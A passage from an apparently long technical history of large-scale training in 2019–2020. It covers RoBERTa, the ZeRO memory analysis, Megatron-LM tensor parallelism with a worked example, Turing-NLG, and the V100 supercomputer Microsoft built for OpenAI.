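| Microsoft | 1,024 | 64 DGX-2 | 44 minutes | 31.3 |
| Amazon | 1,536 | 192 cloud servers | 53.6 minutes | 57.2 |

Microsoft's four runs are the best evidence on scaling, since they come from one table and use one type of server. With 64 times as many GPUs, training went 45 times faster and used 41% more GPU time. Most of the extra GPU time came from the last step, from 256 GPUs to 1,024. Faster code for a single GPU increases the share of time spent on the all-reduce, because the arithmetic takes less time while the all-reduce takes as long as before.

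### RoBERTa and the case for training longer

All the sub-hour runs produced roughly the model that Google had released in 2018. In July 2019, in *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington asked whether that model was as good as its design allowed, or whether Google had stopped training it too early. They changed the training but kept the design of BERT-Large, except for a bigger vocabulary that raised it to 355 million parameters.

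The RoBERTa team trained in mixed precision on DGX-1 servers with 32 GB V100s. They used batches of 8,000 sequences, small enough for ordinary Adam. In a preliminary test on BERT-Base, they compared batches of 256, 2,000 and 8,000 sequences with the number of passes through the text held fixed. Accuracy on MNLI was 84.7%, 85.2% and 84.6% respectively, so the larger batches did no meaningful harm. They also dropped BERT's second task, judging whether two passages belong together, and picked new tokens to hide each time a sequence came up. They skipped BERT's initial phase of training on short sequences and used full-length sequences throughout.

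Liu and colleagues report that the first 100,000 steps, on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, took "approximately one day" on 1,024 V100s. They don't give a time for the final model, which trained for 500,000 steps. If the speed stayed the same, it took about five days, or 5,000 GPU-days, so one day is probably too low for the released model by a factor of five.

| Model and text | Steps | Sequences processed | GPU-days | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
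|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, books and Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 256 million | (TPUs) | 90.9 | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | about 1,000 | 93.6 | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa, ten times the text | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | about 1,000* | 94.0 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, ten times the text | 300,000 | 2.5 billion | about 3,000* | 94.4 | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa, ten times the text | 500,000 | 4.1 billion | about 5,000* | 94.6 | 90.2% |

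*Inferred from the speed of the first 100,000 steps.

The biggest improvement came before Liu and colleagues added any text. But that model was also trained on three times as many sequences as BERT, most of them longer, and with several changes to the recipe, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training longer. The later comparisons change one thing at a time. Using ten times as much text for the same number of steps added 0.3 points on MNLI, and training for five times as many steps on that text added another 0.9.

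These gains matter more than the time records because they changed what researchers could conclude about BERT. By mid-2019 several newer designs, including XLNet, had beaten BERT, but RoBERTa then matched or beat XLNet on most tests using BERT's design. Comparisons with an undertrained BERT had exaggerated the advantage of XLNet's design. The design still had some advantage, since in Liu and colleagues' comparison XLNet scored 94.0 on SQuAD with the same text, batch size and number of steps as the original BERT. Even after 500,000 steps, RoBERTa showed no sign of overfitting, and the team expected more training to help.

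The work on speed was also useful for long training runs, and probably mattered more there than in setting records. RoBERTa's first 100,000 steps took about 1,000 GPU-days. A year later, DeepSpeed measured 52 long sequences per second on one V100. At that rate, processing the same number of sequences as in those RoBERTa steps would take about 180 GPU-days, not counting communication between GPUs.

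## Training models too large for one V100, 2019 to early 2020

BERT-Large leaves most of a V100's memory free, so every GPU can hold a full copy of it, but a model four or five times as large does not fit. Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, from 2019, splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, a method known as tensor parallelism. Microsoft's ZeRO, from the same year, keeps data parallelism but avoids storing the same numbers on every GPU. Microsoft used both methods for Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model announced in February 2020.

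### Sixteen bytes per parameter

In FP16, the weights of the largest GPT-2 model take up only 3 GB, yet a 32 GB V100 can't train it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, explain why by listing what a GPU stores for each parameter during mixed-precision training with Adam:

| Stored number | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the two passes | FP16 | 2 |
| Gradient | FP16 | 2 |
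| Master copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 24 GB in mixed-precision training, at 16 bytes each. FP32 training also needs 16 bytes per parameter, so mixed precision doesn't reduce this memory use.

By this count, a 32 GB V100 has room for 2 billion parameters, but only if nothing else uses memory. With a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's activations take about 60 GB. Recomputing most of them in the backward pass cuts that to about 8 GB. Many programs also copy all the gradients into one buffer before an all-reduce, because large messages travel more efficiently. For GPT-2, an FP32 buffer takes 6 GB. Free memory can also be scattered in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw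 training run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

In tests, the largest model that fitted on one GPU had 1.3 billion parameters, though the paper gives 1.4 billion elsewhere. Microsoft's post announcing Turing-NLG also gives 1.3 billion, and Nvidia used a 1.2-billion-parameter model for its single-GPU tests. So GPT-2 was slightly too large for one GPU. Adding more V100s with ordinary data parallelism wouldn't have helped, because each GPU still has to hold all 16 bytes for every parameter.

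### How Megatron-LM splits a layer

The obvious way to divide a model is pipeline parallelism, which puts the first few layers on one GPU, the next few on another, and so on. Each GPU has to wait for the one before it, so with four GPUs and a single batch, only one is working at any moment. Google's GPipe software reduces the waiting by splitting the batch into smaller pieces and sending them through one after another, but some GPUs still sit idle at the start and end of each step.

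*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) instead splits every layer across the GPUs, so that they all work on the same layer at the same time. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results often, and the paper's contribution was a way of splitting layers that keeps these exchanges to a minimum.

Each layer of a GPT-2-style model has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies the GeLU function to every number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix B. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Megatron-LM puts some of the columns of A and the matching rows of B on each GPU.

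A small example shows why this works. Suppose X is a single token with two values, (1, 2). A has the rows (1, −3) and (2, 2), and B has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, replace GeLU with a function f that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. On one GPU, X × A is (5, 1), f changes nothing, and multiplying by B gives (8, 14). Two GPUs reach the same answer like this:

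| Step | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Its column of A | (1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Input × column | 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 1 × (−3) + 2 × 2 = 1 |
| After f | 5 | 1 |
| Its row of B | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Value × row | (5, 10) | (3, 4) |
| After the all-reduce | (8, 14) | (8, 14) |

The two GPUs don't have to exchange data until the last line. Each column of A produces one complete number, so the GPU holding that column can apply f to it immediately. That number is then multiplied by only one row of B, which is on the same GPU.

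Splitting A by rows would not work as well. GPU 1 would multiply the first input value by the row (1, −3) and get (1, −3), while GPU 2 would multiply the second value by (2, 2) and get (4, 4). These add up to the correct (5, 1), but each GPU has only its own part. If both apply f before adding, they get the wrong result, (1, 0) + (4, 4) = (5, 4). To add before applying f, they would need an extra all-reduce in the middle of the block.

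In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, A has 3,072 rows and 12,288 columns, so each of eight GPUs holds 1,536 columns of A and 1,536 rows of B.

Attention is easier to split because it already consists of separate heads. Each head compares tokens using its own columns of the query, key and value matrices. The 8.3-billion-parameter model has 24 heads per layer, so each GPU computes three whole heads. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs, and Megatron-LM splits it by rows, like B.

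Each layer therefore needs four all-reduces per step, in this order:

1. In the forward pass, after the matrix that combines the attention heads.
2. In the forward pass, after the second feed-forward matrix.
3. In the backward pass, once the gradients have come back through the first feed-forward matrix.
4. In the backward pass, once they have come back through the query, key and value matrices.

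The all-reduces in the backward pass are necessary because each GPU multiplied the whole input by only its own columns of the weight matrix. Each GPU can therefore compute only part of the gradient for that input, and the parts must be added together before backpropagation continues.

Megatron-LM runs some small operations, such as layer normalization, in full on all eight GPUs, because repeating the work takes less time than exchanging the results. It splits the output layer, which computes a score for each of about 51,200 possible tokens at every position. For a batch of eight sequences, the GPUs would have to exchange about 420 million scores. Instead, each GPU combines the scoring of its own share of the vocabulary with the loss calculation, so the GPUs exchange numbers on the scale of one per position, or about 8,000.

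All of this took only a few additions to an existing model written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. According to *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA's 2019 post on the project, earlier systems were harder to use because they relied on custom compilers, scaled poorly or required changes to the optimizer.

### Why the split stays inside one server

The all-reduces are few but large. In the 8.3-billion-parameter run, each group of eight GPUs processed eight sequences at a time. One all-reduce then covers 8 × 1,024 tokens with 3,072 values each, or 50 MB in FP16, and a ring of eight GPUs makes each one send 88 MB. Nvidia also recomputed activations, which repeats the two forward all-reduces, so there were six per layer. Over 72 layers, each GPU sends

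72 × 6 × 88 MB ≈ 38 GB per step.

That takes 0.25 seconds at full NVLink speed, 150 GB/s each way. It would take 3 seconds through a single 100-gigabit network port, longer than a whole step of the actual run, which took 2.65 seconds. The GPUs can do little else in the meantime, because the next multiplication depends on the sum. Data parallelism tolerates slower links better, because a GPU can send one layer's gradients while it computes another's.

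Microsoft's measurements support this. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model with Megatron-LM across two DGX-2 servers and got about 5 TFLOPS per V100, or 4% of peak. NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes a later 530-billion-parameter model that still used eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server, with pipeline parallelism between servers.

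The rule limits model size. The sixteen V100s in a DGX-2 have 512 GB of memory in total, enough for 32 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. The largest model that Rajbhandari and colleagues could train this way had 20 billion parameters, and Shoeybi and colleagues put the limit at about 16 billion.

### The 8.3-billion-parameter run

Nvidia trained its largest Megatron-LM model on 32 DGX-2H servers with 512 V100s. The model's 8.3 billion parameters took up 133 GB, at 16 bytes each. Eight GPUs shared one copy, so each held about 17 GB, which left roughly half its memory for everything else. Each server held two copies, so the cluster held 64. Under data parallelism, each copy processed 8 of the 512 sequences in a batch, and every GPU then all-reduced its gradients with the 63 other GPUs that held the same slice of the model. Each GPU sent about 4 GB per step for this, mostly over the network,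 compared with 38 GB over NVLink to the GPUs sharing its copy.

As a baseline for speed, Shoeybi and colleagues first trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single V100. It ran at 39 TFLOPS, which they call 30% of peak. That percentage implies a peak of about 131 TFLOPS, higher than the V100's usual 125. NVIDIA (2018) rates the sixteen GPUs in a DGX-2H server at 2.1 petaFLOPS in total, or about 131 TFLOPS each. Shilov (2018) explains in *NVIDIA Unveils DGX-2H Server with 450W Tesla V100 GPUs* that this server runs its V100s at higher clock speeds.

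The full cluster of 512 GPUs reached up to 15.1 petaFLOPS, or 29.5 TFLOPS per GPU, which is about 23% of peak and 76% of the single-GPU speed. The 76% figure is the scaling efficiency in the paper's abstract. The main text has 74%, but for a version of the model with 32 attention heads instead of 24. Fewer heads made training slightly more efficient in Nvidia's tests, which may explain the difference.

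Most of the efficiency loss came from splitting the layers. One copy of the 32-head version on eight GPUs ran at 77% efficiency, and running 64 copies in parallel lowered that by only three percentage points. In these tests the model grew with the number of GPUs, so each GPU had large matrices to multiply. Splitting a model that already fits on one GPU is much less efficient. When Nvidia spread the 1.2-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs without enlarging the batch, training was only three times as fast.

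### How much of the arithmetic the model needed

Utilization of 23% sounds easy to use in the hardware-time method, but it matters whether Nvidia counted the operations that the GPUs repeated to recompute activations. The paper doesn't spell this out. It is possible to work it out from NVIDIA's *MegatronLM’s Supercharged V1.0*, a post about a later version of the software. There, one V100 trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 62.4 TFLOPS and took 1.288 seconds per step of eight sequences, which comes to 8.0 × 10^13 operations. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the model needs

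6 × 1.2 × 10^9 × 8,192 ≈ 5.9 × 10^13 FLOP,

while counting the repeated forward pass, at 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, gives 7.9 × 10^13. So Nvidia counted the repeated operations in this figure. It also compares the 62.4 directly with the paper's 39, so the paper's figures presumably include them too.

That changes the total for the 8.3-billion-parameter run. Nvidia trained for 300,000 steps, or 157 billion tokens, and operation counting gives

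6 × 8.3 × 10^9 × 157 × 10^9 ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Shoeybi and colleagues give a total of 12 zettaFLOP (1.2 × 10^22 FLOP), which is 15.1 petaFLOPS multiplied by 9.2 days. That is about 1.5 times the 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP that training required. Recomputation accounts for a factor of 1.33, and most of the rest probably comes from treating a top speed as the average. If only the required operations are counted, the 512 GPUs averaged about 19 TFLOPS each, or 15% of peak. The lower total is the better one for comparing Megatron-LM's training compute with that of other models.

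The later software raised single-GPU speed on the same type of server from 39 to 62.4 TFLOPS, or 48% of peak. An 8.7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs ran at 79.6% of that speed per GPU. At this speed, the 9.2-day run would have taken about six days.

### What the larger model gained

Nvidia trained models of three sizes on the same 174 GB of text, collected from Wikipedia, news sites, stories and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It used the same batch size and number of steps for all three, so each processed the same amount of text.

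| Parameters | V100s | Days | GPU-days | WikiText103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 3.8* | 240* | 19.31 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 128 | 9.9* | 1,270* | 12.76 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 9.2 | 4,710* | 10.81 | 66.5% |
| Previous best | | | | 16.43 | 63.2% |

*Calculated from the reported time for one pass through the data. The 300,000 steps amount to 4.4 passes.

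Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10.81 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely words. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage of four or five sentences. GPT-2 held the previous record using a filter that ruled out some common words, and Nvidia's largest model beat that record without one.

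Because the model was trained on so much web text, its training data might have included some of the test text. Nvidia removed the WikiText103 test articles from its Wikipedia data, then found that at most 10.8% of the eight-token sequences in the test set also appeared in the training data. That is close to the 9.1% overlap between WikiText103's own training and test sets, so leakage probably doesn't explain the result.

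The gains shrank as the models grew, at least on these tests. Going from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters took five times the GPU time and added 16.5 points on LAMBADA. Going from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion took almost four times the GPU time and added 4.8 points. The largest model's perplexity on held-out text was still falling when training stopped, so it could have learned more.

Nvidia also used Megatron-LM to train versions of BERT with up to 3.9 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that enlarging BERT from 336 million to 1.3 billion parameters made it worse. Nvidia traced the problem to the position of layer normalization, which DeepSpeed also moved in its fast BERT runs. After Nvidia moved it, accuracy on MNLI rose with model size, from 89.7% at 336 million parameters to 90.9% at 1.3 billion and 91.4% at 3.9 billion.

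### ZeRO: dividing what data parallelism duplicates

In ordinary data parallelism, 64 GPUs store 64 identical copies of the master weights and of Adam's averages, and every GPU computes the same update. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication with ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), in which each GPU stores these numbers for only a 64th of the parameters and updates only those parameters.

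This requires no additional communication. An all-reduce sends data round the ring of GPUs twice. After the first trip, each GPU already holds the complete gradient sum for one piece of the model, and ZeRO assigns that same piece to the GPU to update. The GPU applies Adam to it, and the second trip distributes the updated weights instead of the gradients. Weights and gradients are both in FP16, so the amount of data is the same.

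The gradients can be divided next. Once the GPUs have added up a layer's gradients during the backward pass, only the GPU responsible for that piece needs the sum, and the others can delete their gradients for it. Dividing the FP16 weights is harder because every GPU needs every layer's weights at some point. The GPU that stores a piece sends it to the others just before they use it, and they discard it afterwards. This happens in both the forward and backward passes, which raises the total traffic by half.

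Rajbhandari and colleagues work through an example with 7.5 billion parameters and 64 GPUs. The gigabytes on each GPU, not counting activations, are:

| What the GPUs divide | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer states | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 | 90 | 120 |
| Optimizer states | 15 | 15 | 1.4 | 31.4 |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 15 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| Everything | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

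Here the optimizer states are the FP32 master weights and Adam's two averages, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Microsoft started with them because dividing these alone among the GPUs removes almost three quarters of the memory. The remaining 31.4 GB would fit on a V100 but leave almost no room for activations. In tests with 64 GPUs, the largest model that trained this way had 6.2 billion parameters, still nearly five times the limit for plain data parallelism.

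If the GPUs divide all the parameters, gradients and optimizer states among themselves, the memory needed on each GPU falls as the cluster grows. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB for these, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues said that even if such a model fit in memory, it would still be impractical to train. Scaling up from Nvidia's 67-minute BERT run on 1,024 V100s, they estimated that training would take 140 days on as much text as BERT used, and more than a year on a realistic amount.

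### The 100-billion-parameter speed test

Microsoft released ZeRO in February 2020 as part of DeepSpeed, the training library it later used for its 44-minute BERT run. The launch post, *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, advertised support for models with over 100 billion parameters. This version divided only the optimizer states. *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* presented a second version, which also divided the gradients, and advertised up to ten times faster training for models of that size.

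The May 2020 version of the ZeRO paper gives the measurements behind this claim. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 V100s in 25 DGX-2 servers. They combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM, splitting each layer across the sixteen GPUs of one server and using data parallelism between servers. Each GPU handled 6.25 billion parameters, which would normally take 100 GB of memory. Dividing the optimizer states and gradients among the servers reduced this to 16 GB.

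Activations also took up too much memory, because tensor parallelism leaves every GPU in the group with a full copy of each layer's input. At this size, with 32 sequences per server, those inputs take up 67 GB in FP16, though Rajbhandari and colleagues give 60 GB in one passage and 33 GB in another. They had each GPU store a sixteenth of every input and collect the rest from the others when the backward pass needed it. This added less than 10% to the traffic of tensor parallelism.

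The GPUs ran at over 38 TFLOPS each, about 30% of peak, for a total of 15 petaFLOPS. This was a speed test, which needs only enough steps to time, and nobody trained a 100-billion-parameter model. Training one on the 157 billion tokens that Nvidia used for Megatron-LM would have taken the 400 GPUs roughly 70 to 100 days, depending on whether the 38 TFLOPS includes recomputed operations. The team also timed a model with 170 billion parameters, close to the size of GPT-3, but didn't train it.

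The claimed tenfold speedup comes from a comparison in which Microsoft ran the 100-billion-parameter model with Megatron-LM alone, splitting each layer across 128 GPUs in eight servers. Memory was so tight that each copy of the model could process only two sequences at a time. This was a poor way to use Megatron-LM, and Shoeybi and colleagues had recommended adding pipeline parallelism for models of more than 16 billion parameters. The test shows that tensor parallelism alone was impractical at this size, but not that ZeRO was ten times faster than the best alternative.

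ZeRO's training speed also rose more than proportionally, which is unusual, when the team went from 64 to 400 GPUs on a 60-billion-parameter model. Each added server reduced the memory that every GPU needed for gradients and optimizer states, and the team used the freed memory for larger batches, which keep the tensor cores busier. The total batch grew from 64 sequences to 1,600. Rajbhandari and colleagues argue that models this large can still train well at such batch sizes, but a speed test can't confirm this.

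### Turing-NLG

The largest model that Microsoft trained with ZeRO was Turing-NLG, announced on 10 February 2020. It has 17 billion parameters in 78 layers and was then the largest published language model. Microsoft copied Megatron-LM's training recipe of 300,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and used the same type of text so that the two models would be comparable.

Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on 256 V100s. NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model* lists the hardware as 16 DGX-2 servers with 16 V100s each, and The Register (2020) also reported 256. Accounts of the run also mention 4 GPUs, the number that shared one copy of the model, and 1,024, the number Microsoft says it would have needed with Megatron-LM alone.

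The memory calculation explains the difference between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. With Megatron-LM alone, Microsoft would have had to split each copy of the model across sixteen GPUs, using about 17 GB on each. Dividing the optimizer states among 64 copies allowed it to use four GPUs per copy instead, at about 18 GB each. With 64 copies processing eight sequences apiece, this reduced the total from 1,024 GPUs to 256. Microsoft also reports a threefold gain in throughput, but this can't come from a direct comparison on Turing-NLG itself, because Megatron-LM couldn't divide the model's 28 attention heads evenly among sixteen GPUs.

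Microsoft gave no training time, and a spokesperson told The Register that the company planned no further papers on the model. The ZeRO paper does report a sustained speed of 41.4 TFLOPS per GPU, or 33% of peak. By operation count, training 17 billion parameters on 157 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, twice as much as Megatron-LM. At 41.4 TFLOPS each, 256 GPUs would need 17 days, or 23 if the reported speed includes recomputed operations. That is 4,500 to 6,000 GPU-days, not much more than Megatron-LM's 4,710 for a model half the size.

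This estimate may be somewhat low. Rajbhandari and colleagues say that Microsoft trained Turing-NLG with the version of ZeRO that divides both optimizer states and gradients, but according to the launch post, Microsoft used the earlier version, which divides only optimizer states. If the 41.4 TFLOPS figure comes from the newer version, the original run could have been slower.

| | Megatron-LM | Turing-NLG | ZeRO speed test |
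|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.3 billion | 17 billion | 100 billion |
| V100s | 512 | 256 | 400 |
| GPUs per copy of the model | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Copies | 64 | 64 | 25 |
| Reported TFLOPS per GPU | 29.5 | 41.4 | over 38 |
| Fully trained | yes | yes | no |

Turing-NLG reached a perplexity of 10.21 on WikiText103, compared with 10.81 for Megatron-LM, a fairly small improvement for twice the parameters and twice the arithmetic. Outsiders had little chance to find out what else Turing-NLG could do, because Microsoft offered only a private demo to a small group of academics.

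At 17 billion parameters, Turing-NLG was also close to the most that one DGX-2 server could hold with tensor parallelism alone. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. They favour two explanations. One is that splitting a model across servers takes a lot of engineering, and a team that has done that work may as well build something much bigger. They are not very confident in this explanation, because the practitioners they wrote to hadn't mentioned it as a major reason for their choices. The other is that GPT-3, ten times the size of any earlier language model, became the model that other teams tried to outperform.

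## The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPUs and GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100s. Between the two, in July 2019, it agreed to move its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft built it a machine with 10,000 GPUs, more than six times as many as Amazon used in its 54-minute BERT run.

### How the deal came about

Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud provider, according to more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the technology news site GeekWire reviewed in January 2026. By 2016 Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. In August 2016 Sam Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years, and OpenAI made Azure its main cloud.

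In June 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. The request was probably for a much bigger system than the one Microsoft eventually built, since a server usually holds several GPUs. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained to colleagues that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

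A year later Scott was arguing for a much larger deal. He had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, and the gap worried him. Six weeks before the companies announced the investment, he and Nadella discussed it in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that later became a court exhibit. Scott wrote that the ambitions of OpenAI and Google's two AI labs were driving the design of data centres, chips and networks. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted the deal, and why he would make sure Microsoft's infrastructure teams delivered.

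That same month, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report from the trial in May 2026, they argued partly that Azure needed a customer whose work was demanding enough to show what Microsoft had to build. Google already had that advantage. Bill Gates was less sure about the investment and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI.

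The companies announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Microsoft (2019) said they would jointly build new supercomputing technology in Azure and that OpenAI would move its services there. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. The court documents also show an option for a second billion dollars.

The $1 billion was an investment in OpenAI, not the price of the machine, though HotHardware's *Microsoft And OpenAI Team To Build A 285,000-Core Azure Supercomputer* described it as money for the supercomputer project. The same article notes that the machine's cost was undisclosed. Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, later said the cost of a project was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. That remark doesn't establish what this machine cost, because Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Microsoft delivers on OpenAI promises*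 includes it in an account of tens of thousands of A100s, the chip that followed the V100.

### The build and the announcement

GeekWire's trial report dates the first supercomputer to within six months of the deal, so by about January 2020. Microsoft executives gave two different years at the company's 2024 developer conference, according to Lockwood, who keeps a list of Microsoft's public statements about its AI machines. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that Microsoft built the machine "back in 2019", while Scott said 2020. Both could be right if the work continued into the new year. Either way, the machine was probably running for some months before the public heard of it.

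In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer built as a single system exclusively for OpenAI. It gave only three specifications: 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft also ranked the machine among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

### Which GPU it used

Microsoft didn't name the GPU, and both its spokesperson and OpenAI gave reporters no details about the chips, according to The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020). The Register later updated its article to say that the machine used V100s and AMD's second-generation Epyc processors, citing unnamed industry sources.

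The GPT-3 paper came out later that month. It describes the V100s used to train GPT-3 as part of a Microsoft cluster but doesn't identify the cluster. Later in 2020, Microsoft wrote in an Azure blog post, *Bringing AI supercomputing to customers*, that OpenAI had used the top-five supercomputer to produce GPT-3.

Together these two statements show that the machine contained V100s, but not that all 10,000 GPUs were V100s, since GPT-3 used only part of the cluster. Microsoft also said in its announcement that ordinary Azure customers could rent the same accelerators and networks, and Azure was then renting out clusters of V100s connected by InfiniBand. This suggests that the rest of the GPUs were V100s too, but doesn't prove it, because a cloud company rents out many kinds of chip.

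The clearest confirmation came years later from Microsoft, in Russinovich's presentation slides *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, which list the May 2020 machine as "10,000 V100 GPUs". The figure is round, and Microsoft has never published an exact count.

### What the specification implies

At the V100's usual peak of 125 TFLOPS in half precision, the whole machine could reach

10,000 × 125 × 10^12 = 1.25 × 10^18 operations per second,

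or 1.25 exaFLOPS. In one day at that speed it would do 1,250 petaflop/s-days of work. No real training run comes close to peak, but even at 20% to 30% utilization the machine would do 250 to 375 petaflop/s-days in a day. Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM needed about 90, so the OpenAI machine could in principle have repeated that nine-day run in six to nine hours. (In practice, a model of that size would be hard to spread efficiently over so many GPUs.)

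Microsoft gave the network speed per server but not the number of GPUs in each server, so the bandwidth per GPU depends on an assumption:

| GPUs per server (assumed) | GPU servers | Network per GPU, each way | NVLink speed ÷ network speed | CPU cores per GPU server, if it had them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 12.5 GB/s | 12 | 114 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 6.25 GB/s | 24 | 228 |
| 16 | 625 | 3.1 GB/s | 48 | 456 |

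Each server most likely had eight GPUs. Nvidia's DGX-1 had eight V100s and four 100-gigabit ports, for the same total of 400 gigabits per second, and the Amazon cloud servers in the BERT run also had eight V100s each. If so, the machine had 1,250 GPU servers, and each could send 50 gigabytes per second over the network.

The number of CPU cores seems to contradict this. If The Register's sources were right about the processors, each had at most 64 cores, so 1,250 servers with two processors each had at most 160,000, well short of 285,000. Four GPUs per server would fit the core count better. But the machine may also have included servers with no GPUs, which OpenAI had good reason to want. Its Dota 2 system learned by playing the game, and running enough copies took 128,000 CPU cores but only 256 GPUs. OpenAI's engineers also wrote in 2021 that they ran both GPU servers and CPU-only ones.

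With eight GPUs per server, the network gave each GPU the same bandwidth as in the DGX servers that Nvidia and Microsoft had used for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. The machine was much larger than those clusters, but its connections between servers were no faster, so splitting a layer across servers was still a bad idea. Azure's next generation of servers, the A100 servers that Microsoft announced later in 2020, had 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second for each GPU, four times as much.

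### Was it one of the top five?

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Owners have to run this test and submit the result. Microsoft never did so for the OpenAI machine, and in 2020 it wouldn't give The Register a benchmark speed, so its claim was about where the machine would have ranked. In his slides, Russinovich calls the 2020 machine the "#5 supercomputer" but describes one that Microsoft did submit in 2023 as "#3 in TOP500". Lockwood marks the earlier rank as unconfirmed.

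The claim is easy to check roughly, but not with the 1.25 exaFLOPS figure. The V100's tensor cores are no help with 64-bit arithmetic. For that, the chip relies on its ordinary cores, which run at half their single-precision speed, or about 7.8 TFLOPS. The GPUs' combined 64-bit peak was therefore

10,000 × 7.8 × 10^12 = 7.8 × 10^16 operations per second,

or 78 petaFLOPS, a sixteenth of the half-precision figure. The CPUs might have added another 11, if each core did 16 operations per tick at 2.5 GHz.

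In May 2020, Frontera, at the University of Texas, ranked fifth with a theoretical peak of 38 petaFLOPS, and China's Tianhe-2A ranked fourth with 100. At 78 or 89 petaFLOPS, the OpenAI machine falls between them, as The Register guessed from the ranking claim alone.

The list uses measured speeds, though, which are always lower than the peak. HotHardware put the score needed for fifth place at just over 23 petaFLOPS, or 30% of the OpenAI machine's peak GPU speed. Frontera had reached about 60% of its peak, and Summit, the top system, reached 148 petaFLOPS out of 200, or 74%. Summit is the better guide because it also ran on V100s. At Summit's efficiency, the OpenAI machine would have scored about 58 petaFLOPS. Its network may have been less suited to the test, but it would have missed fifth place only if its efficiency had fallen below 30%.

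The claim was probably true, at least against that month's list, but it is little guide to how well the machine could train language models. Comparing the 1.25 exaFLOPS with Summit's 148 petaFLOPS would make the OpenAI machine look eight times faster, when Summit's 64-bit peak was about two and a half times the OpenAI machine's. Phil Waymouth, who helped negotiate the deal for Microsoft, later said that OpenAI needed far larger clusters of GPUs than anyone in the industry had tried to build. That may be true of companies, but a government laboratory had already built Summit.

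### How OpenAI ran its clusters

A cluster also needs software to decide which server runs which program. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that engineers more often use to run websites. In Kubernetes, a node is a computer (physical or virtual), and a pod is one or more related programs running on a node. Two posts by OpenAI's engineers, three years apart, describe how they adapted Kubernetes.

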